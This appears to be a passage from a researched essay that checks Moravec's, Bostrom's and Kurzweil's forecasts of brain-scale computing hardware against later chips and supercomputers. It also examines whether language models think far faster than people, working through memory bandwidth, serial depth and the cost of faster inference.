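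*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats this model as a useful intuition rather than an exact way to find the critical size. It also describes how Merrill and colleagues (2025) measured that size directly. They continued training copies of a partly trained language model with different batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that still gave the same results from the same amount of text. That size started small, grew rapidly during training and then levelled off.

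Larger training runs can use larger batches. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports earlier findings that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training data. Even fairly small runs have some room for larger batches. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a small model on 10.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, using batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The larger batches cut the number of steps from about 40,000 to about 5,000 and hardly changed the final error. All the batch sizes tested were below the critical one.

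The other way to use more chips is to divide the network itself, giving each chip some of the layers or part of every matrix. The chips must then exchange results during each step. Splitting a matrix among more chips leaves each with less arithmetic to do between exchanges, until they spend most of their time waiting for data.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates how large a training run can get before data movement seriously limits chips like NVIDIA's H100, introduced in 2022. Above about 10²⁸ operations, the chips would achieve a falling share of their peak throughput. At about 10³¹ operations, training would reach a "latency wall" that would make larger runs infeasible.

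For comparison, NVIDIA specifies a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which could perform up to 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. Running constantly at that peak, it would perform 10²⁸ operations in about five and a half months. Reaching 10³¹ in the same time would take a thousand such data centres.

A rough calculation shows why latency becomes decisive at that scale. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight. A run of 10³¹ operations would then use nearly 6 quadrillion tokens. With batches of 4 million tokens, the run would take 1.4 billion steps, and each step could last only about 5.5 milliseconds if training were to finish in three months. In that time, signals would have to pass through every layer in both directions and between chips along the way. Batches four times as large would allow 22 milliseconds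 per step, if they were still below the critical size.

According to the 2024 estimate, runs could exceed its ceiling by at least a few orders of magnitude with much larger batches, or with dramatically faster networks and a tenfold cut in latency. Rubin's links carry three to four times as much data per second as the H100's, and NVIDIA has reduced the time its chips spend coordinating transfers. More bandwidth shortens the time needed to send a large block of numbers, but it does not remove the delay before the first one arrives.

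## Did the predicted dates for brain-scale hardware hold?

Bostrom's dates held. Moravec's roughly held for processing power but not for memory, and Kurzweil's failed by the threshold he set in 2005. A $1,000 graphics card of 2025 performs about half of Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but has less than a thousandth of the memory he thought a human mind would need. Its speed falls short of Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ operations per second by a factor of 11 in the most favourable unit and 180 in 32-bit arithmetic.

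### Growth in operations per dollar

Whether operations per dollar slowed down along with clock speeds depends on which operations one counts, and on which machines.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil tracks the best machine of each period and finds that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, a doubling every 16 months. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, measures the AI chips that companies bought. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes, so one 8-bit operation counts as much as two 4-bit ones. On this measure, inflation-adjusted performance per dollar grew 49% a year between early 2023 and late 2025 (margin of error 36% to 66%). Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to about 100% a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

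Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit arithmetic to keep old and new chips comparable, but notes that newer chips often run faster in less precise formats. Progress in 32-bit arithmetic has been slower, with operations per dollar doubling about every two and a half years across 470 graphics chip models released between 2006 and 2021.

| Period | Measure | Doubling time (months) |
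|---|---|---|
| 1980s | MIPS per dollar (Moravec) | 18 |
| Late 1990s | MIPS per dollar (Moravec) | 12 |
| 1994–2004 | Microprocessor performance per dollar (Thompson) | 21 |
| 2005–2023 | Calculations per dollar, best machine (Kurzweil) | 16 |
| 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations per dollar, 470 graphics chips | 30 |
| 2023–2025 | Bit-operations per dollar, AI chips sold (Epoch AI) | 20 |

None of the rates after 2005 matches the annual doubling that Moravec and Kurzweil saw around 2000. The 32-bit rate for graphics chips is also slower than every earlier rate in the table. But AI chips have recently improved about as fast as microprocessors did in the decade before clock speeds stalled.

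The graphics-chip trend leaves out a large gain that came just before it began. In 2005 Intel listed its 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 at $851, so $1,000 bought about 18 billion 32-bit operations per second. In late 2006 NVIDIA released the GeForce 8800 GTX, its first graphics card that programmers could easily use for general calculation, at $599, and $1,000 bought about 580 billion. Switching from central processors to graphics chips had doubled the figure five times in 18 months. Over the next 18 years it doubled another 6.6 times, reaching 56 trillion when NVIDIA launched the RTX 5080 at $999 in January 2025.

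From 2005 to 2025, 32-bit operations per dollar doubled every 20 months. This is nearly the rate implied by Kurzweil's 2005 figures without the contribution from clock speed, which show prices halving every 19 months. The close agreement is partly luck, since the switch to graphics chips had little to do with the price of transistors. But the slowdown is about as large as one would expect if price-performance had lost only the contribution from clock speed.

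The same switch to graphics chips explains most of the gap between Kurzweil's series and the graphics-chip series. Doubling every 2.46 years gives a 160-fold increase in 18 years, while Kurzweil's series rises 11,200-fold, 70 times as much. His series implies that $1,000 bought about 12 billion calculations per second in 2005, roughly the speed of a Pentium 4, so his increase includes the 30-fold jump from such processors to graphics chips. Counting lower-precision calculations could easily account for the remaining factor of two.

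### Moravec's $1,000 computer

Moravec predicted that 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, would "arrive in home computers before 2030". The RTX 5080 graphics card is a convenient test because it launched at almost exactly $1,000. AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X, a 16-core desktop processor that cost $649 in 2024, is a fair comparison for general-purpose instructions. The table assumes that all its cores run at 5.7 GHz and complete eight instructions per cycle, which no real program achieves.

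| Unit | Operations per second for $1,000 | Share of Moravec's 10¹⁴ | Share of Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose instructions | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1% | 0.01% |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 56% | 0.6% |
| 16-bit arithmetic in matrix units | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 230% | 2.3% |
| 4-bit arithmetic in matrix units | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 900% | 9% |

Moravec's forecast misses by a factor of about 90 if MIPS is taken literally to mean general-purpose instructions. But Moravec did not always use the unit that way. When he compared Deep Blue with a brain, for example, he counted the work of its special-purpose chess chips. He also warned that a machine built for one task can't imitate other machines, and that a universal machine may need ten or more times the resources of a specialised one.

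A graphics card falls somewhere between the two. Programmers can use it for any calculation, but it reaches full speed only when thousands of operations can run at once. Moravec derived his estimate from programs that detect edges and movement in images, and their operations can run this way. Arithmetic on a graphics card is therefore a reasonable unit for his forecast, though somewhat generous. His count of 100 instructions per detection included steps such as fetching data, while the card's rating includes only arithmetic, at its theoretical peak.

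By the 32-bit measure, the card has more than half the speed Moravec required, and several years of the 2020s remain. Adjusted for inflation, his $1,000 of 1998 was worth about $1,950 in early 2025. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, launched at $1,999, meets his threshold with 1.05 × 10¹⁴ 32-bit operations per second. However, Moravec meant $1,000 for a whole computer, and shops often charged far more than the launch price for the RTX 5090. In 16-bit arithmetic, the $699 RTX 3080 had already met the threshold in 2020, with 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

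### The missing memory

Moravec also set a memory requirement, which summaries of his forecast usually leave out. He assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, which gives 100 terabytes. That is about 6,000 times the RTX 5080's 16 gigabytes. Closing the gap would take 12.6 doublings, or about 25 years if memory per dollar doubled every two years.

He thought the two requirements would be met together because computers had always had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS (million instructions per second) of speed. He argued that customers kept this ratio steady by considering whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or memory. Bostrom relied on the same ratio when he treated speed as "the critical parameter on the hardware front".

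Graphics cards departed from the usual ratio of memory to speed. The RTX 5080 has one byte of memory for every 3,500 32-bit operations it can perform per second. Moravec noted that audio and video processors had many MIPS for each megabyte, but he expected machines that deal with people to stay near the usual ratio.

Buying the memory separately doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary computer memory typically cost about $3 per gigabyte in mid-2025, so 100 terabytes would have cost about $300,000. Five 20-terabyte hard disks would hold the same amount for a couple of thousand dollars, but reading them from end to end would take about 22 hours.

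The memory requirement may be too high. According to the blog review *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), Kurzweil's 2005 estimate of the brain's memory was 10¹³ bits, or 1.25 terabytes, which is only about 80 times what the card holds. Large language models are closer in size to Kurzweil's figure than to Moravec's. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion weights and takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight.

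Even a terabyte doesn't fit in a $1,000 machine, so AI companies run their largest models in data centres, where many users share one copy of the weights. If a $400,000 server answers 400 people at once, the hardware costs $1,000 per person. That matches Moravec's target price, although he expected each human-like machine to have its own computer.

### Bostrom's supercomputers

Bostrom predicted that the best supercomputers would reach 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008. They did so in 2005, and Bostrom recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by October of that year. IBM had expected faster progress. Bostrom reported in 2000 that the company expected its next machine to exceed 10¹⁵ by about 2005, but no supercomputer reached that speed until 2008.

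Bostrom predicted that hardware would reach his upper estimate, 10¹⁷ operations per second, between 2015 and 2024. In June 2018, the American machine Summit became the first to pass that speed on the test used for the usual supercomputer ranking, which solves a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak above 10¹⁷ two years earlier. In 32-bit arithmetic, China's Tianhe-2 had a peak of about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ in 2013, before Bostrom's range began.

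Counting general-purpose instructions gives a later date. Japan's Fugaku, which led the ranking in 2020, has no separate accelerators and 7.6 million processor cores. At four instructions per cycle, these could complete about 7 × 10¹⁶ instructions per second, still a little short of Bostrom's estimate. But Bostrom counted the bits that arrive at synapses, and an operation on 64-bit numbers does far more than handle one bit, so Summit's 2018 result is already a strict test.

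Summit had more than five times the memory Bostrom thought necessary. He allowed about one byte per synapse, or 500 terabytes in all, and Summit had 2,800 terabytes.

Growth in supercomputer speed also slowed after 2005. The record speed doubled about every 13 months between Bostrom's starting point in 1997 and Blue Gene/L in 2005, every 17 months from then until Summit, and every 20 months from Summit to El Capitan, which took the lead in November 2024. Bostrom's forecast held because his range allowed for doubling times of up to 18 months.

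Supercomputers reached the predicted speeds partly because budgets grew. The computer Bostrom mentioned in 1997, capable of 3 trillion operations per second, cost $94 million, while El Capitan cost about $600 million. Bostrom preferred to measure what a fixed sum, such as $100 million, could buy, and his forecast also held by that measure. At Epoch AI's average performance per dollar for late 2025, $100 million of AI chips could perform almost 9 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per second, about 90 times his upper estimate of the brain's computing power.

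Bostrom expected AI laboratories to get brain-scale machines up to ten years after the first supercomputer reached that scale. By the lower estimate of the brain's computing power, it took about seven years. If each core performed up to 10 billion operations per second, the 16,000 cores Google used to train a neural network in 2012 would have had a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

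### Kurzweil's two thresholds

Computerwoche lists Kurzweil as predicting that $1,000 of computing would perform 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020, while his 2005 formula gives 2023. In June 2024 he told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that the latest machine on his chart performed 135 billion calculations per second per dollar. That is 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, about 1/74 of the 10¹⁶ threshold he used in 2005. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he uses a higher figure of half a trillion per dollar, which is still only 1/20 of the threshold for $1,000.

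In the 2024 book Kurzweil nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". His price-performance figures contradict this, at least for hardware. The 2005 formula required a 220,000-fold increase between 2005 and 2023, about 20 times the 11,200-fold increase he reports. The formula also started about four times too high in 2005, and these two errors together account for the whole shortfall.

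The schedule looks intact partly because Kurzweil lowered the threshold in his new book. *Will our children become cyborgs?* notes that his estimate of the brain's processing power fell from 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2005 to 10¹⁴ in 2024. Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a collection of points from the book, traces the lower number to a 1993 debate in which Kurzweil told the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that about 10¹⁴ would be enough "to begin to emulate human intelligence". He also discussed estimates near 10¹⁴ in *The Singularity Is Near* but chose 10¹⁶ to be cautious, so he didn't invent the lower number to rescue the forecast. But he attached the date to 10¹⁶, and the forecast should be judged against that number.

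At Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years, counted from the RTX 5080, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second in about 2031 and 10¹⁶ 16-bit operations per second in about 2034. Reaching 10¹⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic would take until about 2043 at the slower rate for graphics chips. Adjusting the $1,000 for inflation since 2005 makes each date one or two years earlier. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the 2005 book's argument, gives Kurzweil's next milestone as 10¹⁷ operations per second for $1,000 in the early 2030s. At the 1.7-year doubling time, $1,000 would buy that many 4-bit operations per second in about 2037.

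### A continuous trend or a generous unit?

Kurzweil defends the long trend by arguing that it has never depended on one technology. He told Science Friday that it had continued at the same pace from relays to transistors to integrated circuits. By this account, graphics chips and AI accelerators are the next step, and the end of clock-speed growth mattered little. Moravec had made a similar argument about earlier alarms. He recalled that experienced engineers in the mid-1970s warned that chips would soon overheat and lose data to stray radiation. Research laboratories already had solutions, and companies paid to develop them once they became necessary.

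The blog review, written by a sceptic about machine consciousness, offers some independent support. The reviewer measured Kurzweil's chart and found 52 doublings in 80 years, or one every 18.4 months. The curve was flat from 1978 to 1988 and then took five or six years to catch up, so the trend had already recovered from one long stall.

Defenders can also say that Kurzweil had cheap, imprecise arithmetic in mind. His 2001 projection assumed that specialised hardware would make a neural network's calculations at least a hundred times cheaper. The matrix units and 4-bit numbers in NVIDIA's Rubin chip, which together raise its throughput about 260-fold, support that assumption, and counting only 32-bit arithmetic would leave out a gain he had predicted.

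Critics have good reasons to distrust the smoothness of the curve. According to the blog review, its last two points are Google's TPUs, AI accelerators that customers could rent but not buy, so someone had to estimate a price. Epoch AI, which faces the same difficulty, values Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and acknowledges that this makes them look like better value. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's GB300. A chart of the best machine in each year will also tend to favour whichever new kind of chip is measured in the most favourable unit.

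Gains from shorter numbers can't continue for long, either. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would reduce each number to a single bit. Even if every bit-operation counted as a full calculation, $1,000 worth of TPU v6e would perform 3.6 × 10¹⁵ per second, about a third of Kurzweil's 2005 threshold.

The defenders are right that the trend moved to new hardware, but neither forecaster foresaw all of the details. Moravec expected components based on the interference of electron waves to begin replacing ordinary transistors by about 2008. Manufacturers instead kept the ordinary transistor and arranged it differently. The fairest unit for judging each forecast is one that matches how its author derived his estimate. Low-precision arithmetic suits Kurzweil's forecast best, and it still misses by a factor of 11.

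### Hardware first, software later

A supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power in 2005, and no human-level AI followed. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined the assumption that such hardware should lead to human-level AI. They attributed to Moravec, Vinge and others an argument with two premises: cheap hardware will exceed the brain's processing power within several decades, and human-level software will probably follow within two decades of that. The conclusion is that human-level AI will arrive before 2060.

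In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of his and Shulman's talk, Sandberg accepted the premise about hardware but questioned the one about software. Faster computers had clearly helped with chess, computer vision and text processing, but better algorithms often brought larger improvements. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Shulman and Sandberg suggested that invention was a serial bottleneck. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand working for ten, because each experiment has to wait for the results of the last.

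If software is the limit on AI, hardware keeps improving while the software problem remains unsolved. By the time researchers find the missing idea, they will have far more computing power than one human-level AI needs and could run many copies, or faster ones. Shulman and Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and concluded that pessimists about software should expect AI to arrive late but suddenly. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, and progress afterwards can go only as fast as hardware grows.

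In Kurzweil's account of neural networks, by contrast, the idea came before the hardware needed to make it practical. He recalls that in 1964 he asked Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early single-layer network, about its limitations. Rosenblatt already thought that stacking several layers would overcome them. According to Kurzweil, the approach remained impractical until the mid-2010s, by which time computing had become about 2.8 billion times cheaper than in 1969.

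Neither account distinguishes training an AI system from running it, but the difference matters a great deal for modern AI. The largest training runs of 2025 took more than 10²⁶ operations. A computer with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 32,000 years for that, and one with Bostrom's 10¹⁷ would need 32 years. Running a trained system takes much less computing power. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its weights for each word fragment, so it needs about 3 × 10¹² operations per second to produce 50 fragments a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain.

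Moravec partly anticipated the computing demands of training. He wrote that big computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the training and pass the results on to every robot. But he didn't include the factory's computer in his predicted date. Because training takes so much more computing power than running a model, an overhang can also appear when hardware is the limit, contrary to Shulman and Sandberg's argument. A company that trains a model on every chip it can afford can then use the same chips to run a very large number of copies.

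Much of the computing power for training came from larger budgets. Epoch AI's figures add up to about $4 billion of spending on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending rose 16-fold while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the performance bought each quarter grew 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounted for three-quarters of that growth, which an extrapolation of what $1,000 buys could not have predicted.

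Algorithms also changed how much ability a given amount of hardware could provide. Our World in Data notes that better software often runs much faster on the same hardware. These gains don't necessarily make the best AI cheaper, though. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that larger models and longer reasoning have offset, and in some cases more than offset, falling prices at higher levels of performance.

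By 2025, the most capable AI systems had learned from enormous quantities of text and other data, which none of the hardware calculations included. Kurzweil and Bostrom had expected engineers to learn the software from the brain. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, Kurzweil argued that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling every year. AI Impacts objects that this shows progress in understanding the brain would be fast in some sense, but not that it would keep up with hardware. Kurzweil's timetable had computers simulating an entire human brain by 2025, but nobody had a working simulation of one by then.

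Yet by December 2026 the predicted dates for AI itself look better than this record would suggest. Vinge had predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil had predicted that in 2029 a machine would be able to do anything a person can. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Broader work is harder for AI, but results there have improved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its model matched or beat human professionals on 41% of a set of real freelance projects. The best system scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced that test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will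 arrive in 2027.

If Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI proves right, AI will reach that level before $1,000 buys the 10¹⁶ calculations per second he thought it required. Supercomputers passed Moravec's threshold two decades before that date without producing human-level AI.

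## Do AI systems think far faster than people, as predicted?

Language models write faster than people, but probably by a factor of tens or hundreds, not the million that some writers predicted. The weak point of the prediction was its assumption that a machine mind would be faster than a brain by as much as a transistor is faster than a neuron. The prediction didn't depend on clock speeds continuing to rise, because by 2005 transistors were already millions of times faster than neurons.

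### A subjective year in 31 seconds

Vinge had imagined a mind running a million times faster than its human keepers. Yudkowsky (2008) gave a physical argument for that number in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse uses more than a million times the physical minimum energy. Yudkowsky concluded that it is physically possible for a brain of the same size and temperature to work a million times faster, which would let a mind running on it live through a subjective year every 31 seconds.

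Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, excerpted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a 2 GHz processor. The processor is ten million times faster, but Bostrom gives this as a difference between components and doesn't say that a digital mind would think ten million times as fast. The blog post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* does claim a million-fold speed-up in thought, on the assumption that brain-like circuits could compute a thought in about 1,000 clock cycles.

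A more cautious version appears in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It starts from transistors that switch a billion times a second and neurons that fire a hundred times a second, then supposes that each firing takes 1,000 transistor operations in sequence:

1 billion ÷ 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

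At that speed a subjective year would take 53 minutes.

All these figures use the firing rates of very active neurons. Peak rates are a better guide than average rates to how quickly one step of thought can follow another, because a neuron that fires once in ten seconds can still respond within milliseconds when the right signals arrive. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates that an average neuron fires only 0.1 to 2 times a second. Using that average would make the gap at least a hundred times larger than Bostrom's.

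### Serial causal depth

Yudkowsky (2013) later made the point more generally in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He treated time as an economic resource that lets events happen one after another, and called it "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, however many engineers were available. He also pointed out that Intel hadn't doubled its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast, though he thought it could have afforded to. He took this to mean that Intel expected its best discoveries to depend on earlier ones. Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft, suggested that Intel might instead have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

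A brain can perform few steps in sequence each second. Feldman and Ballard's "hundred-step rule" of 1982 explains why: neurons fire around a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in about a second, such as recognising a face, can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps. The visual system may carry out billions of operations in that time, but nearly all of them must happen in parallel. Bostrom suspected that the true number of sequential steps was only a few dozen.

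Computers can carry out far more steps in sequence than people can. Yudkowsky estimated that a 2013 processor could perform 10¹⁴ sequential operations in a day. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10¹² remarks. He acknowledged that each operation, such as multiplying two numbers, is rather simple.

He also noted that a processor from 2008 would have done almost as well, since serial speeds had hardly risen since 2004. The speed advantage over neurons had built up during the decades of clock-speed growth, and it remained when the growth stopped:

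| Year | Clock speed | Clock cycles per neuron firing, at 200 firings a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 740 kHz | 3,700 |
| 1993 | 66 MHz | 330,000 |
| 2005 | 3.8 GHz | 19 million |
| 2026 | 5.7 GHz | 29 million |
| 2018, if clock speeds had kept growing | 270 GHz | 1.4 billion |

By 2018, clock speeds were about 70 times lower than they would have been without the plateau. That shortfall hardly matters for an argument that needs only a millionfold speed advantage, because the advantage is already twenty millionfold.

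In 2013, Yudkowsky was cautious about whether a mind made of transistors would share their speed advantage. He expected "some sort of incredibly fast thinking" eventually, but said it was hard to guess when. He thought the first AI that people designed would probably start with a "huge excess burden of serial difficulty", meaning that it would need many more sequential steps than a good design would.

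### Why a language model is so much slower than its transistors

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. To choose each token, the computer passes numbers representing the text through the model's layers in order. It then adds the token to the text and starts again at the first layer. Each pass needs the token produced by the previous one, so the passes for a single reply must run one after another, as a long serial computation.

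Ege Erdil, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, worked out how long a pass takes on NVIDIA's A100, a chip with a clock speed of 1.41 GHz. Fetching a number from the nearest cache takes about 30 clock cycles, and from the next one 200 to 350. With other overheads, the chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds to multiply two matrices of any size, which is more than 6,000 cycles. To get close to its full throughput, it needs matrices so large that each multiplication takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model might have 100 layers with two multiplications in sequence in each:

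100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

That makes 50 tokens a second. This limit applies only if the operator uses the hardware efficiently, though Erdil, writing when the H100 was NVIDIA's latest chip, presented it as the reason no AI service was much faster. If the operator let most of the arithmetic circuits sit idle and each multiplication took only the minimum 4.5 microseconds, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model could write about 1,100 tokens a second.

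The brain avoids much of this delay by having a separate synapse for every connection, all able to work at once. A chip has far fewer circuits than a large model has weights, so each circuit must process many weights one after another. One reader who replied to Erdil estimated that an H100 has about 560,000 circuits for multiplying and adding. In a model with 175 billion weights, each circuit would have to process about 310,000 weights for every token. At 1.76 billion cycles a second, the chip could then complete at most 5,700 passes a second, even if every number arrived without delay.

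Numbers don't arrive that quickly. A large model's weights don't fit into the small, fast memories beside the arithmetic circuits, so the chip has to read them from its main memory again for every pass. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights per token, each one byte long, and the chip can read 8 terabytes a second:

8 trillion bytes per second ÷ 100 billion bytes per token = 80 tokens per second

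Clock speed doesn't appear in this calculation. Halving the number of bits in each weight would double the limit to 160 tokens a second. Using fewer weights for each token also raises the limit. Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active weights, would have a limit of 250 tokens a second by the same arithmetic, though the complete model is too big for one chip. Engineers can also have a small, fast model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them all in a single pass. This works best when the next words are easy to predict.

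### What extra speed costs

AI companies use each reading of the weights to serve many customers. Once a chip has fetched a weight, it can use it for the next token in a hundred conversations. The chip in the example would produce 8,000 tokens a second in total, but each customer would still receive no more than 80.

To speed up a single reply, the company can divide the weights among several chips, which read their shares at the same time. The chips then have to exchange results before the next layer can begin. The speeds in the table are calculated for a model with 100 layers and two exchanges per layer, each taking 10 microseconds, which adds 2 milliseconds per token. They are also based on the assumptions that the same number of customers share each pass, that a token averages three-quarters of a word, and that a fast typist writes two words a second. The speeds are upper limits for an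 idealised machine, not measurements of any service.

| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second | Relative cost per token | Compared with a fast typist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 0 | 80 | 1 | 30 times as fast |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 | 280 | 2.3 | 105 times as fast |
| 64 | 0.2 | 2 | 460 | 11 | 170 times as fast |

Going from 8 chips to 64 makes each token almost five times as expensive but the reply only about 60% faster. The last row would be much better if the chips exchanged data more quickly, so the numbers depend at least as much on the network between the chips as on the chips themselves.

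Yudkowsky had considered a related objection in 2013. The first advanced AI might already use a large share of the world's computing power and still think slowly, so its developers couldn't easily speed it up. He found this hard to rule out, but replied that an AI that needs so much hardware probably has poor algorithms, which leaves more to gain from improving them. For the same reason, he added, deliberately building a slow AI on a huge amount of hardware might not give people more time.

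### Compared with a person

People are slow by most measures of output. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister of Caltech use a typing speed of 120 words a minute, and Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* gives their overall finding as about 10 bits of information a second. Zheng and Meister also examined blindfolded speedcubing, in which competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking, because finger speed doesn't limit the study phase. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, that phase lasted about 5.5 seconds. Specifying one of the cube's roughly 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements takes 65 bits, so the competitor took in about 12 bits a second, hardly faster than typing. This figure measures only the information in the result, which takes the brain a great deal of work to produce.

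Erdil converted 50 tokens a second into about 20 words a second, twenty times the speed of a fast typist, which he put at one word a second. Compared with someone typing 120 words a minute, the model is only ten times as fast. He also described 50 tokens a second as not far from human reading speed, which somewhat understates the model's advantage, since most people read about four words a second.

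A model writing 30 times as fast as a typist would finish a year's worth of typing in 12 days, and one writing 170 times as fast would need about two days. To finish in 31 seconds, a model would have to write 2.7 million tokens a second. Each of the 200 matrix multiplications in a pass would then have to take less than 2 nanoseconds, or about four cycles on NVIDIA's Rubin. A matrix multiplication on the A100 takes at least 4.5 microseconds, which is 2,400 times too long. Even a specialised chip a hundred times faster than that would be too slow.

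Counting sequential steps instead of words gives AI a somewhat larger speed advantage over people. At 50 tokens a second, Erdil's model performs 10,000 sequential matrix multiplications a second, a hundred times as many steps as a brain can perform under the hundred-step rule. This comparison is rough, because there is no reason to think that one multiplication achieves as much as one round of neural firing.

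Erdil preferred to compare throughput. He put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the same as an H100, and concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which models think faster than humans. That conclusion goes too far, because throughput doesn't determine how soon a single answer arrives. Erdil later accepted, in an exchange with a reader, that a language model's serial speed is more than ten times a typist's.

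How long a model takes on a task also depends on how much it writes, and it may need more words than a person to reach the same answer. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning at 80 tokens a second finishes in about 21 minutes. That is 23 times as fast as an expert who needs eight hours, but about half as fast as one who needs ten minutes.

Chess is an extreme example. Yudkowsky estimated that Kasparov examined two moves a second, while Deep Blue examined 200 million positions. The machine was about 100 million times as fast at the elementary step, but the match was close, so Kasparov evidently got far more out of each move he examined. Erdil adds that ordinary computers of 1997 could also play at the level of the top humans, but only with orders of magnitude more time to think. An AI system can therefore be as good as a person but much slower.

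### Would purpose-built hardware close the gap?

None of this refutes *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, which discusses what is physically possible, not existing models. The supplement begins with a machine that has separate circuits for each neuron, wired to calculate which neurons fire next. It concedes that such a simple device probably couldn't do a brain's work, and that it couldn't learn because its wiring would be fixed. The allowance of 1,000 sequential operations per firing is meant to cover the missing complexity. The supplement describes this as generous, but nobody knows how many steps a faithful imitation of a neuron needs.

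The reader who counted the H100's circuits similarly proposed giving every weight in a neural network its own circuit. No weight would have to wait for a free circuit, and each layer could run about a million times as fast as in a brain. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100.

Erdil objected that a machine with 10¹⁵ such circuits, roughly one for each synapse in the brain by some estimates, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes more than 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a clock whose signal had to reach every part in each cycle couldn't tick faster than about 300,000 times a second. The reader answered that chips don't need to share a clock, and that a signal only has to reach the next layer.

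The reply answers the objection about clock speed, but signals would still have to cross the whole machine to complete a thought. A three-kilometre path would take 10 microseconds. The same reader estimated that neurons account for about 187 milliseconds of a quick human reaction, so such a machine could still be more than 10,000 times as fast if all other delays were negligible. That happens to match the 2025 version of the argument but is well below the million-fold one. The economic objection is stronger because, as the reader acknowledged, running many slower tasks on the same chips earns more.

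### Problems that extra chips can't speed up

Instead of making each model faster, an AI company could run more copies, but whether this works as well depends on the problem. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. A group of people could fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each number depends on others, so the group has to work through a chain of deductions and extra people hardly help.

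The paper calls a problem parallel if a network of simple circuits can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. The network's width may grow faster, but not exponentially. For an input of a million items, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20, so a depth of 20 layers or 400 (20 squared) would qualify, but a depth of a million would not. Problems that no such network can solve are "inherently serial". Liu and colleagues assume that some problems are inherently serial even though they can be solved in a manageable time. Most theorists believe this, but the paper doesn't prove it.

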